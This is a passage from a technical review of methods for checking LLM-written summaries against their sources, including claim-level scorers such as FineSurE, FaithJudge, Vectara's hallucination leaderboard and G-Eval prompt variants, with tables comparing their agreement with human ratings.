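DCR and ACUEval both raised consistency but lowered completeness, as this view predicts. According to Yun and colleagues, a reviser that finds a small error may delete the whole sentence, including a correct key fact, instead of just replacing a phrase. The trade-off does not apply equally in both directions, though, since feedback on missing facts raised completeness by 15.6 points and also improved consistency and conciseness.

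Listing all the faults in one prompt improved all three qualities without further training. Yun and colleagues also tried improving the qualities one at a time, which worked less well. Average completeness varied by up to 7.9 points depending on which quality came last. In ReFeed's training examples, a larger model backtracks when fixing one fault would cause another, and rejects feedback that looks wrong. The examples list the faults in random order, and with ReFeed that variation in completeness was 0.5 points.

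ReFeed gained more consistency than either method that targeted consistency alone, so at least for these summaries the conflict was avoidable. But the summaries came from the nine UniSumEval models, the weakest of which are far behind current LLMs. The summaries scored low before revision, especially for completeness, and a summary with many kinds of faults can improve in every respect at once. In Zhou and colleagues' study, many models already scored above 95 for consistency, which leaves a reviser fewer errors to remove and more correct facts to lose by mistake.

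## The view that summaries should be checked claim by claim

Yun and colleagues could improve summaries in the ReFeed experiments because their model received a list of specific faults. A consistency rating of 3.4 would have been much less useful, since it does not identify the wrong sentence or distinguish one serious error from three slight ones. Some researchers therefore want to replace ratings with counts. In claim-level checking, a person or an LLM splits the summary into small statements, checks each one against the source, and reports the share that the source supports. Question-answering scorers such as QAFactEval already work similarly, using questions instead of statements.

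### One summary, several scores

Suppose the Eiffel Tower article is longer and has six key facts: the tower will close, the closure will be on Monday and Tuesday, workers will repair a lift, ticket holders will get their money back, the repair will cost two million euros, and the tower will stay open until midnight for the rest of the week. It also mentions in passing that the lift broke down during a school visit. A summariser produces, "The Eiffel Tower will close on Monday and Tuesday while workers repair a lift. The lift broke down during a school visit. Ticket holders will not get their money back."

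The summary makes five claims, about the closure, the days, the repair, the school visit and the lack of refunds. The article supports the first four and contradicts the last. Three of the five are key facts.

| Measure | What is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level consistency | 4 of 5 claims supported | 0.8 |
| Pass/fail label | At least one false claim | Fail |
| Completeness | 3 of 6 key facts covered | 0.5 |

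Anyone who accepts these lists of claims and key facts will get the same results. A rating from 1 to 5 depends much more on the judge, because G-Eval's consistency scale does not define what each score means. This summary could reasonably get a 4 for being four-fifths right, a 2 for misleading ticket holders, or a 1 for containing any false statement. Weighting the scores does not remove this ambiguity. If ten of the judge's 20 answers are 4 and the other ten are 2, the weighted score is 3, which the judge never gave.

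Counting loses information too. The claim-level score would also be 0.8 if the only error were about the school visit, which matters far less to readers than the refunds. The pass/fail label would be the same if all five claims were false.

### FineSurE's two tasks and three formulas

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, object to G-Eval because a single rating doesn't show which sentences are faulty, and because the definitions of coherence and relevance are too vague even for human raters. Their method gives an LLM two tasks, each with its own prompt.

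The first task is fact checking. The LLM reads the source and the summary, and for each summary sentence it writes a one-sentence reason and then picks one of nine categories. The categories are "no error", seven specific errors, such as a wrong person or thing, a wrong time or place, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, or information that is not in the source, and a last category for any other error.

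The second task is key fact alignment. The LLM receives the summary and a list of key facts, each a short sentence with one piece of information. For each key fact, it outputs whether the summary conveys the fact and, if so, the numbers of the sentences that do. People supply the list where possible. Otherwise an LLM extracts up to 16 key facts from the reference summary.

A program then calculates three scores from the answers:

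consistency = sentences with no error ÷ all sentences in the summary

completeness = key facts matched to at least one sentence ÷ all key facts

conciseness = sentences matched to at least one key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary

For the Eiffel Tower summary, consistency is 2/3, or 0.67, because the third of its three sentences is false. Completeness is 3/6, or 0.5. Conciseness is 1/3, or 0.33, because only the first sentence conveys any key facts.

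The consistency score here is 0.67 instead of 0.8 because FineSurE counts sentences, not claims, so the score depends on punctuation. If the summariser had joined all five claims in one sentence, consistency would be 0 and conciseness would be 1. XSum-style summaries are a single sentence, so they can only score 0 or 1 for consistency.

### How FineSurE compares with G-Eval

Song and colleagues tested consistency on FRANK, a set of 2,246 news summaries in which people had marked the errors in each sentence. For completeness and conciseness they used REALSumm, a set of 2,500 CNN/DailyMail summaries with human lists of key facts. The table gives the Pearson correlations with human scores for individual summaries. GPT-4 was the judge for both G-Eval and FineSurE.

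| Scorer | Consistency | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.324 | 0.484 | 0.387 |
| QAFactEval | 0.841 | – | – |
| G-Eval | 0.841 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| FineSurE, human key facts | 0.833 | 0.688 | 0.505 |
| FineSurE, LLM-extracted key facts | – | 0.571 | 0.438 |

FineSurE, which checks each sentence, was effectively tied with a single rating on consistency. Its Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.839, against 0.834 for the single rating. This weakens the case for replacing ratings with counts, especially because the human scores were themselves shares of error-free sentences, which is what FineSurE estimates.

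G-Eval's consistency correlation is far higher on FRANK (0.841) than on SummEval (0.507), but the calculations differ. Liu and colleagues computed a correlation across the 16 summaries of each article and averaged the results, whereas Song and colleagues computed one correlation across all the summaries. FRANK also mixes CNN/DailyMail summaries, which are mostly accurate, with XSum summaries, which are mostly not. A scorer can probably raise its correlation on FRANK a good deal just by telling the two kinds apart.

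FineSurE's clear advantage over G-Eval is in completeness and conciseness. The comparison favours FineSurE because G-Eval has no rating for either quality, so Song and colleagues used its coherence and relevance ratings as loose substitutes for completeness and conciseness, respectively. FineSurE still did much better when they wrote G-Eval prompts for the two qualities.

One of their examples is a summary of a CNN/DailyMail report of a murder. The summary covers eight of the ten key facts that people had listed. FineSurE found seven, while G-Eval rated the summary 2 out of 5 for completeness. FineSurE was given the list of key facts, but G-Eval had to identify the important content itself. Part of the difference therefore comes from having the list, not from counting the facts. When an LLM extracted the key facts instead, FineSurE's correlation for completeness fell from 0.688 to 0.571.

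Counted scores were also more stable. Song and colleagues ran each method three times and measured how well the runs agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. FineSurE reached 0.921 for consistency, 0.853 for completeness and 0.908 for conciseness, compared with 0.906, 0.799 and 0.759 for G-Eval.

FineSurE can usually identify which sentences contain errors, which a rating cannot do, but it names the type of error correctly only about half the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, it detected whether a sentence contained an error with a balanced accuracy of 86.4 per cent, but named the right type only 42.2 per cent of the time. The newer GPT-4o reached 52.6 per cent. Guessing among the seven types would give 14.3 per cent.

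### FaithJudge and the use of human-marked examples

A judge can also improve on a bare rating if it sees examples of hallucinations in other summaries of the same article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind called FaithJudge. The judge receives the article, the summary to assess, and several other summaries in which people have marked the hallucinated words, linked them to the relevant part of the source and labelled them. The label is "unwanted" if the source contradicts or does not support the words, "benign" if they are true but absent from the source, and "questionable" if the case is unclear.

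For example, if three other summaries of the Eiffel Tower article say the tower will close "for a week", an annotator will have marked those words and pointed to "Monday and Tuesday" in the article. A judge that has seen these notes is more likely to catch a new summary that says the tower will be shut "until the weekend". FaithJudge returns one verdict for the whole summary, consistent or hallucinated, without splitting it into claims.

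Tamber and colleagues tested the method on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten LLM-written summaries each, chosen because automatic detectors had disagreed about them. The judge saw nine annotated summaries and assessed the tenth. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 per cent. The best result without the examples was 68.8 per cent, from the same LLM with a different prompt, so the 15-point gain came from the new prompt and its examples. The gain was smaller on summaries from RAGTruth, another human-labelled set that detectors find easier, where accuracy rose from 80.3 to 84.9 per cent.

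FaithJudge's balanced accuracy of 84 per cent comes from catching 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and passing 176 of 203 consistent ones, so it still misses nearly one hallucinated summary in five. The calculation leaves out the 151 summaries labelled benign or questionable. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as hallucinated, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for the prompt without examples. As they added more examples to the prompt, the judge caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms.

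FaithJudge's ranking of ten LLM summarisers was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than a trained classifier's was. Of the 45 possible pairs of LLMs, FaithJudge reversed the annotators' order for six, and the classifier reversed it for 16.

### Vectara's leaderboard

That classifier is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), and the ranking comes from a public leaderboard that Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, has run since 2023. Vectara trained HHEM to compare a source with a summary and return a number from 0 to 1. It is a small model, with 110 million parameters in the open version, and unlike an LLM judge it does not follow instructions. Vectara keeps most of the training data confidential.

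Vectara's leaderboard has the LLM under test summarise every article in a private collection, following a fixed prompt. HHEM scores each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards this rate, so a model could look accurate by refusing the difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate.

The first collection had about 1,000 articles with a median length of about 217 words. By August 2025 the best models all had hallucination rates near zero, and the lowest rate in a copy of the results on Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard* is 0.6 per cent. Vectara replaced the collection in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology, and about half are complex texts like the reference manual for an electronic device.

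The rates rose sharply on the new leaderboard. At its launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3 per cent. The models best known for reasoning did worse. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 per cent. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the pattern is still informative.

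Vectara attributes the increase to longer and harder articles. Within the new collection, rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with length, which supports this explanation. But Vectara also rewrote the prompt and switched from an open version of HHEM to its commercial one, so the old and new rates are not directly comparable.

Under a pass/fail label, a longer summary is more likely to fail because it has more chances to contain an error. The new prompt limits a summary to 20 per cent of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries. The hallucination rate can therefore rise even if the LLM gets the same share of its claims wrong. Reporting a claim-level score alongside the rate would show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

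The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three LLMs apply FaithJudge to the same 511 responses by o3-mini, which included summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. The hallucination rate was 12.5 per cent when o3-mini judged itself, 5.7 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 18.4 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick. The judges agreed much more closely on how the three models they assessed ranked. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash put o3-mini ahead of Gemini, by two responses. The rates in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), from 6.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B, are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often each one hallucinates.

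### Omissions and copying

Neither leaderboard measures what a summary leaves out. "The Eiffel Tower has a lift" would pass both, and so would a summary made of sentences copied from the article. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that copying would technically avoid hallucination, and they treat quality as a largely separate question. Vectara's prompt sets a maximum length, which rules out copying the whole article, but it sets no minimum. Vectara also publishes each model's average summary length, but that does not show whether the summaries include the right facts.

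Leaving out completeness can change which model looks best. Song and colleagues used FineSurE to score eight LLMs' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest completeness and GPT-4o the highest conciseness, but GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three, had the highest consistency.

Measuring completeness requires a list of key facts. Song and colleagues suggest that people choose these facts where possible, because priorities differ by field. A doctor needs the symptoms and the recommended treatment, while a sales team needs the customer's problem. Their automatic alternative takes the key facts from the reference summary, which brings back a problem from the older scorers. If the reference contains a hallucination, it can become a key fact, and an accurate summary loses marks for omitting it.

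### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Splitting a summary into claims can create new errors. A checker given only "It will cost two million euros" can't tell whether "it" is the repair or the tower. Splitting can also hide errors. "The tower will close because a school party damaged the lift" might become "The tower will close" and "A school party was in the lift". The article supports both claims, but the invented cause is no longer there to check.

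False alarms also accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of supported claims and one rejected claim is enough to fail a summary, about 40 per cent of consistent ten-claim summaries would fail.

Tamber and colleagues' comparison of detectors shows when splitting summaries into claims is worth these risks. They ran detectors on four human-labelled datasets, once on whole summaries and once on claims extracted by Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives average balanced accuracy, in per cent. For the general-purpose LLMs, the last column gives the better result from two prompts.

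| Detector | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| MiniCheck (small) | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| HHEM 2.1 | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| o3-mini | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 77.4 |

The weaker detectors in the table did better when checking individual claims, and the stronger ones did better with whole summaries. A small model may struggle to compare two long texts but manage one short statement, whereas a strong LLM can find the errors in a full summary and loses context when the summary is split up. The comparison is imperfect for the general-purpose LLMs because the two columns use different prompts. But the strongest models did better with whole summaries under either prompt, so choosing the better prompt does not explain the result.

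This weakens the case for splitting summaries into claims to detect hallucinations, at least with a capable judge. But splitting still shows which claim is wrong, and a reviser like ReFeed needs to know that even if a whole-summary verdict is slightly more accurate.

### What the checks cost

Checking a five-claim summary takes one LLM call to split it into claims and five more to test them, or just one more if a single prompt lists all the claims. FineSurE needs two calls per summary, plus one per article if an LLM has to extract the key facts. The original G-Eval takes 80 answers per summary, or four with a single answer for each quality. The first two methods are therefore not always more expensive than G-Eval, although their answers are longer than its single digits.

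Claim-by-claim checks need a judge that can follow a strict format. FineSurE's program can only read answers in a structured data format, which some models often fail to produce. In the consistency task, GPT-4 Turbo gave usable answers for 98 per cent of summaries, Llama 2 70B for 86 per cent, and Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, for only 50 per cent. Song and colleagues calculated each model's correlations from its usable answers alone, so the published correlations for weaker judges leave out their failures.

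Human labour is the larger burden, because FaithJudge works only on articles for which people have already annotated other summaries. It therefore suits a fixed benchmark but not a company that wants to check summaries of new documents every day. Tamber and colleagues used one judge to save computation. A majority vote among three LLMs raised balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth summaries from 84.9 to 88.0 per cent, but it triples the number of calls.

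### True claims that the source does not contain

Under the definition used here, a true claim that is absent from the source counts as a hallucination. Judging by this rule requires ignoring outside knowledge, which is difficult for LLMs. FaithJudge labeled 50 of the 84 benign summaries in FaithBench as consistent. When Tamber and colleagues added a separate "benign" label, the judge assigned it to only ten of the 84, so they went back to two labels.

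Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, call a claim that is true but unsupported a factual hallucination, and a false one a non-factual hallucination. They built their own dataset because existing ones had few factual hallucinations. Their program added short descriptions to correct summaries. If a summary mentioned Belfast, for example, it added either a correct description, "a city of the United Kingdom", or a wrong one, "a city in America". Their dataset, FHSumBench, has 501 summaries with a factual hallucination, 410 with a non-factual one and 425 with neither.

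Qi and colleagues scored how well the judges sorted the summaries into these three groups using F1, which combines the share of a group's members the judge finds with the share of its picks for that group that are correct, averaged over the groups. Random guessing scored 0.32 and GPT-4o scored 0.46. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step made almost no difference. The best result on FHSumBench, 0.50, came from a procedure in which GPT-4o split the summary into claims, looked for evidence in the article, and then searched a separate store of background knowledge for evidence the article lacked. Larger models did not reliably do better. For example, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters did not improve on the 32-billion version.

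Qi and colleagues examined 30 factual hallucinations that GPT-4o had misclassified when thinking step by step. In 19 of them, it found no hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added description came from the article. In nine, it labeled the true description false for lack of evidence. The other two were reasoning errors. Searching for evidence claim by claim corrected up to 11 of the 19.

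An F1 score of 0.5 makes LLM judges look worse at measuring consistency than they are. If a judge mistakes a true addition for a false one, the summary still correctly fails the consistency check. The damaging error is passing a true addition as supported, and this was the most common error in the 30 cases. The test is also artificial, because every hallucination is a description attached to a name, and some readers would not object to a true addition, such as that Belfast is in the United Kingdom.

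The errors still matter for comparing summarisers. A model that adds accurate background from its own knowledge would lose marks with a strict human annotator but could keep most of them with an LLM judge. Claim-level checking does not remove this bias, because the same LLM, with the same knowledge, judges each claim. But it does let a person look through the claims that passed and find the date of 1889 among them, which they can't do with only a rating of 4.2.

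## How well the consistency and fluency scores match human ratings

Researchers disagree about whether improving consistency lowers quality, but both sides rely mostly on an LLM judge's ratings. Those ratings are weak evidence for either view if they do not measure what people mean by consistency and fluency. Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval's consistency and fluency ratings with human ones only on SummEval (their test on QAGS used a yes/no question), and the two models they used are now old. Other researchers have since changed the prompt, the judge and the summaries, and agreement with human ratings has shifted with each change.

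### Steps, explanations and temperature

Chiang and Lee ran G-Eval on SummEval with GPT-3.5 as the judge and varied one part of the method at a time. Like Liu and colleagues, they collected 20 answers per summary at a temperature of 1, but they calculated a single Pearson correlation over all 1,600 summaries. G-Eval's published figures are averages of the rank correlations for each article, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared.

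Chiang and Lee first tested the evaluation steps that the LLM writes for itself. Adding the steps raised the correlation with human ratings for consistency from 0.328 to 0.370, and also raised it for coherence and relevance, but lowered it for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. All four changes were statistically significant. On a set of chatbot replies, the steps made no significant difference for three qualities and made the ratings of a fourth worse. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, because the steps often just paraphrase the criterion that the judge has already read.

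The form of the answer mattered more. G-Eval prompts the judge to output only a score. Chiang and Lee tried three alternatives, all without the evaluation steps. In the first, they asked a plain question, such as how consistent the summary is with the source, and didn't specify the form of the answer. In the second, they asked for a score followed by an explanation, and in the third, for an analysis followed by a score.

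| What the prompt asks for | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, with evaluation steps (G-Eval) | 0.370 | 0.319 |
| Score only, no steps | 0.328 | 0.361 |
| Answer to an open question | 0.476 | 0.477 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.473 | 0.451 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.537 | 0.479 |

An analysis written before the score could plausibly improve it, but the other two results are harder to explain. An LLM writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score cannot influence it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that must justify its rating picks one that is easy to justify, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones. That does not account for the result for the open question, which GPT-3.5 mostly answered with only a number, as it did when told to give only a score. The open question also restated the criterion in plain words, which may have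 helped by itself.

Asking for an explanation also made the scores less sensitive to temperature. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 and then 0.3, G-Eval's correlation went from 0.370 to 0.256 and 0.290 for consistency, and from 0.319 to 0.288 and 0.261 for fluency. When the model gave an explanation with its score, the correlation for consistency stayed between 0.468 and 0.482. One likely reason for G-Eval's drop is that a low temperature makes repeated answers nearly identical, so their average is a whole number again and the ties return. The runs at lower temperatures also used five answers per summary instead of 20, although Chiang and Lee found that using more than five made little difference.

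Small additions to the prompt had a similar effect. Telling the judge that it was a careful, paid human evaluator cut G-Eval's consistency correlation to 0.248, and a standard preamble about being a helpful and honest assistant cut it to 0.206. For the versions that asked for an explanation or an analysis, the correlation stayed at 0.465 or above with either addition.

### The fault in the fluency prompt

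G-Eval's released fluency prompt uses a three-point scale, while SummEval's human raters used five points. This difference would not matter much by itself, since stretching a scale does not change a correlation, although three points do produce more ties than five. The larger problem is that the prompt bases the score on errors, whereas the raters judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical.

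A judge that follows its instructions closely will therefore agree less with the raters. Chiang and Lee found that the mismatch between the prompt and the raters' criteria significantly lowered the correlation when GPT-3.5 analysed the summary before scoring it, probably because writing an analysis makes the judge stick to the stated criteria. They replaced the prompt with one based on SummEval's definition and a 1-to-5 scale, and the fluency figures in the table above come from that version.

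Chiang and Lee also tried to recalculate G-Eval's published results from the GPT-4 answers and code that Liu and colleagues had released, and got quite different numbers. Their Pearson correlations for GPT-4 were 0.575 for consistency and 0.600 for fluency, so fluency was not a weak point, at least on those answers.

### A reproduction with open models

Fluency scores matched human ratings far less closely in *AllSummedUp*, for which Tanguy Herserant and Vincent Guigue ran six automatic scorers on SummEval. To avoid depending on a company's servers, they ran G-Eval on their own machine with two open models, Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, next to those Liu and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

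| Quality | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.582 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.507 |
| Fluency | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.455 |
| Relevance | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.547 |

Consistency scores still matched human ratings when Gemma or Qwen replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Gemma's agreement with the human ratings was 0.11 higher than GPT-4's, and Qwen's was 0.04 lower. Neither model's fluency scores were related to the human ratings.

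*AllSummedUp* lists each correlation with its difference from the original result, but it appears to calculate these differences from the wrong baseline. The consistency differences are +0.18 for Gemma and +0.03 for Qwen, which implies an original value of 0.44. The same calculation for all four qualities gives 0.57, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.42, which are the reference values for UniEval, the trained scorer that G-Eval was meant to beat. Compared with G-Eval's own results, Qwen's small gain in consistency becomes a small loss, and the relevance gains of 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen become losses of about 0.03 and 0.07. The fluency differences barely change because UniEval and G-Eval had almost the same correlation for fluency.

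Herserant and Guigue attribute such discrepancies to differences in the LLM, the prompt or the software versions. The three-point scale is an obvious possible cause, because a judge that gives nearly every summary a 3 leaves almost no variation to correlate with human ratings. Something else in the set-up may also have lowered the fluency correlations, since UniEval's fell from 0.44 to 0.34 and BARTScore's from 0.35 to 0.22, and neither metric uses G-Eval's prompt or an LLM judge. Counting how often each judge gave each score would help to separate these explanations.

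Neither model size nor running time predicted accuracy well. Qwen is more than twice as large as Gemma, but its scores had a lower correlation with human ratings for every quality. Gemma took about 64 minutes to rate consistency for all of SummEval, and Qwen took more than five hours. UniEval rated all four qualities in five minutes, and its correlation for consistency was 0.43.

### Reasoning models and small models as judges

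Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, tested whether reasoning helps models check a summary against its source. They gave G-Eval's prompts to reasoning models and to similar models that answer directly. Three of the reasoning models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained on its output. The table shows Kendall's tau on SummEval, which is usually lower than Spearman's correlation on the same data.

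| Judge (without → with reasoning) | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.331 → 0.565 | 0.356 → 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → R1 Qwen 32B | 0.449 → 0.540 | 0.348 → 0.281 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 Llama 70B | 0.293 → 0.228 | 0.284 → 0.330 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Llama 8B | 0.312 → 0.251 | 0.094 → 0.148 |
| GPT-4o mini → o3-mini (high effort) | 0.430 → 0.242 | 0.263 → 0.311 |

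Larionov and colleagues highlight DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation for consistency is 70 per cent higher than DeepSeek-V3's. But reasoning lowered the correlation for consistency in three of the five pairs, and o3-mini did much worse than GPT-4o mini. OpenAI has not published the sizes of those two models, so treating them as equivalent is a guess. In all five pairs, the correlations for consistency and fluency moved in opposite directions. There is no obvious reason for this, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a judge chosen for its consistency ratings could easily be a bad judge of fluency.

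More reasoning did not help either. With o3-mini's reasoning effort set to low, medium and high, its consistency scores had correlations of 0.237, 0.235 and 0.242 with human ratings. The reasoning models generally wrote more when they gave a summary a low score, but the length of their reasoning had little to do with how close the score was to the human one.

SummEval's ratings have been public for years, so a recent model may have been trained on some of them. Larionov and colleagues therefore added a second dataset, Eval4NLP, whose human scores are not online. Each summary in it has one overall quality score. DeepSeek-R1 matched these human scores less closely than DeepSeek-V3 did (0.583 against 0.630), although it had done better on consistency in SummEval.

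Small models can also be reasonable judges of consistency. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 open models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters rate the SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. Unlike in the original G-Eval, the judges could write thousands of words of reasoning before giving a score. The best judge, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.555 for consistency and 0.423 for fluency. Among the eight best judges, the lowest correlations were 0.342 for consistency and 0.242 for fluency. The smallest models were useless as judges, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had an average correlation of about −0.01.

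Here too, the effect of reasoning was mixed. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason before answering, did worse than Phi-4 on both consistency (0.486) and fluency (0.367). The reasoning version of the smaller Phi-4-mini did better than the original on consistency (0.402 against 0.342) but much worse on fluency (0.242 against 0.372).

Laddha and colleagues describe consistency as the easiest quality for most of their judges, but this depends on the measure. Spearman correlation with human ratings was higher for coherence than for consistency for six of the eight best judges. They also reduced each rating to a pass (4 or above) or a fail and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa was higher for consistency than for coherence for all eight judges. Phi-4's kappa was 0.519 for consistency and 0.223 for fluency.

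### Closely matched summarisers

Researchers usually want to know whether a new method beats a baseline of similar quality, and rarely whether a good summariser beats a terrible one. Shen and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison on the 66 pairs formed by the 12 abstractive systems in SummEval. They asked GPT-3.5 for a one-sentence reason and then a score, and counted how often its scores and the human ratings gave the same winner. A random choice would be right for a third of the pairs, because two systems can also tie.

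For consistency, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters on 56 of the 66 pairs, GPT-4 on 53, and a version of BARTScore trained on news summaries on 54. When Shen and colleagues kept only the 11 pairs with the closest human ratings, GPT-3.5 agreed on six, GPT-4 on seven, and BARTScore on eight. For fluency, GPT-3.5 agreed on 62 of the 66 pairs and nine of the 11 close ones. Eleven pairs are too few to rank the judges, but the drop in accuracy for consistency is large.

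The judges also agreed less with people when the summaries were better. For each of 12 systems, Shen and colleagues calculated the correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and the human ratings of 100 summaries. They then correlated these 12 correlations with the systems' average human ratings. The result would be near zero if the judge were equally reliable for all systems, but for consistency it was −0.81. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings for systems with an average human rating below 3.5 and poorly for those above 4.7. For GPT-4, the result was −0.60 by Spearman but only −0.10 by Pearson, so the evidence for a decline is weaker.

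Some decline is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a judge's rating is the human rating plus a random error. The correlation between the two is then

correlation = s ÷ √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the human ratings and e is that of the judge's errors. If both are 1 point, the correlation is 0.71. If the summaries are nearly all good, so that s falls to 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.20, although the judge's errors are no larger than before. A low correlation on good summaries is therefore not proof that the judge reads them less carefully. It does mean that the judge's rating reveals little about which of two good summaries people would prefer.

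Shen and colleagues suggest a way to spot unreliable ratings without using human ratings. They score each summary twice, once with the reason-then-score prompt and once with a multiple-choice prompt that describes what each score means. For consistency, the judge tended to agree more with people on systems where the two prompts agreed more, with a Spearman correlation of 0.685 between the two kinds of agreement. The check did not work for relevance.

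### Summaries by newer models

SummEval's summaries come from systems that were current in 2020 or earlier, and LLMs now make fewer and subtler mistakes. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) tested whether checkers can catch these mistakes, using summaries of long documents. One of its datasets was the long-document part of UniSumEval, whose human annotators had marked inconsistent sentences in summaries by nine models. Each checker's score for a summary was based on its verdicts for the individual sentences, not on a 1-to-5 rating. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the checkers' scores and the human scores, grouped by the kind of model that wrote the summaries.

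| Checker | BART and T5 | Open LLMs | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| FineSurE | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

In the last column, only Gemini's correlation is significantly different from zero. The arithmetic above explains much of the drop, since the proprietary models rarely made mistakes and their human scores varied little. GPT-4o's correlation also depended heavily on the dataset, ranging from 0.44 to 0.88 across the four that Zhong and Litman used. The highest figure came from 80 summaries with many errors, written by older models.

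False alarms are a further problem when errors are rare. In the long-document part of UniSumEval, people marked 392 of 5,299 sentences as inconsistent, or about 7 per cent. FineSurE flagged 1,129 sentences and caught roughly 285 of the 392, so about three quarters of the sentences it flagged were consistent. It wrongly flagged only about 17 per cent of the consistent sentences, but consistent sentences outnumbered inconsistent ones by more than 12 to 1.

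The remaining errors can be hard to see. One source in the dataset is a story that opens with Starrett Blade trapped by the space pirate Devil Garrett. GPT-3.5 wrongly described Blade in its summary as a space pirate too, though later passages reveal that he hunts pirates. GPT-4o detected this error, but Gemini did not.

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) sought out difficult cases by choosing summaries on which five popular hallucination detectors disagreed. Tamber and colleagues later tested FaithJudge on the same set. The best detector that Bao and colleagues tried had a balanced accuracy of 62.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4o reached 56.2 per cent with a simple prompt. These figures make the detectors look worse than they are, because Bao and colleagues had used GPT-4o and some of the other detectors to pick the cases, which excluded any article on which every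 detector was right.

The kind of error is more worrying than the number of errors. For nine of the 13 detectors whose errors Bao and colleagues analysed, more than 70 per cent of the errors were failures to flag a clear and unwanted hallucination. A researcher who used one of these detectors on such borderline summaries would undercount hallucinations.

FaithBench provides some evidence against asking the judge for an explanation. Bao and colleagues gave four OpenAI models both a simple prompt and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and all four did worse with the reasoning. GPT-4o's score fell from 56.2 to 52.2 per cent and o3-mini's from 58.9 to 58.2. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models hallucinate while reasoning and are misled by the result. This doesn't refute Chiang and Lee's advice to ask for an explanation, because the prompts also differed in other ways and the models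 gave verdicts rather than ratings. But that advice is based on one older model, and the FaithBench results are a reason to test it on the judge in question before following it.

The best detector in FaithBench was RAGAS, which has GPT-4o check a summary in small pieces. It scored six points higher than GPT-4o judging the whole summary at once. In Tamber and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o did better when it judged whole summaries, so the benefit of splitting seems to depend on the prompt and the dataset as well as the judge.

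### Hotel highlights and a simple baseline

A judge that works on news may also fail on other kinds of text. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied hotel highlights, the one-line descriptions that the travel site trivago generates with an LLM from hotel descriptions and reviews. About 20 people judged whether each of 120 highlights contained a hallucination or a contradiction. The researchers used the share of people who saw an error as the human score and compared several automatic scores with it.

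Measuring how many words a highlight shares with the description gave a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with human ratings. Only a recent entailment model did better, at 0.67. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, reached 0.57, and an older entailment model reached 0.08.

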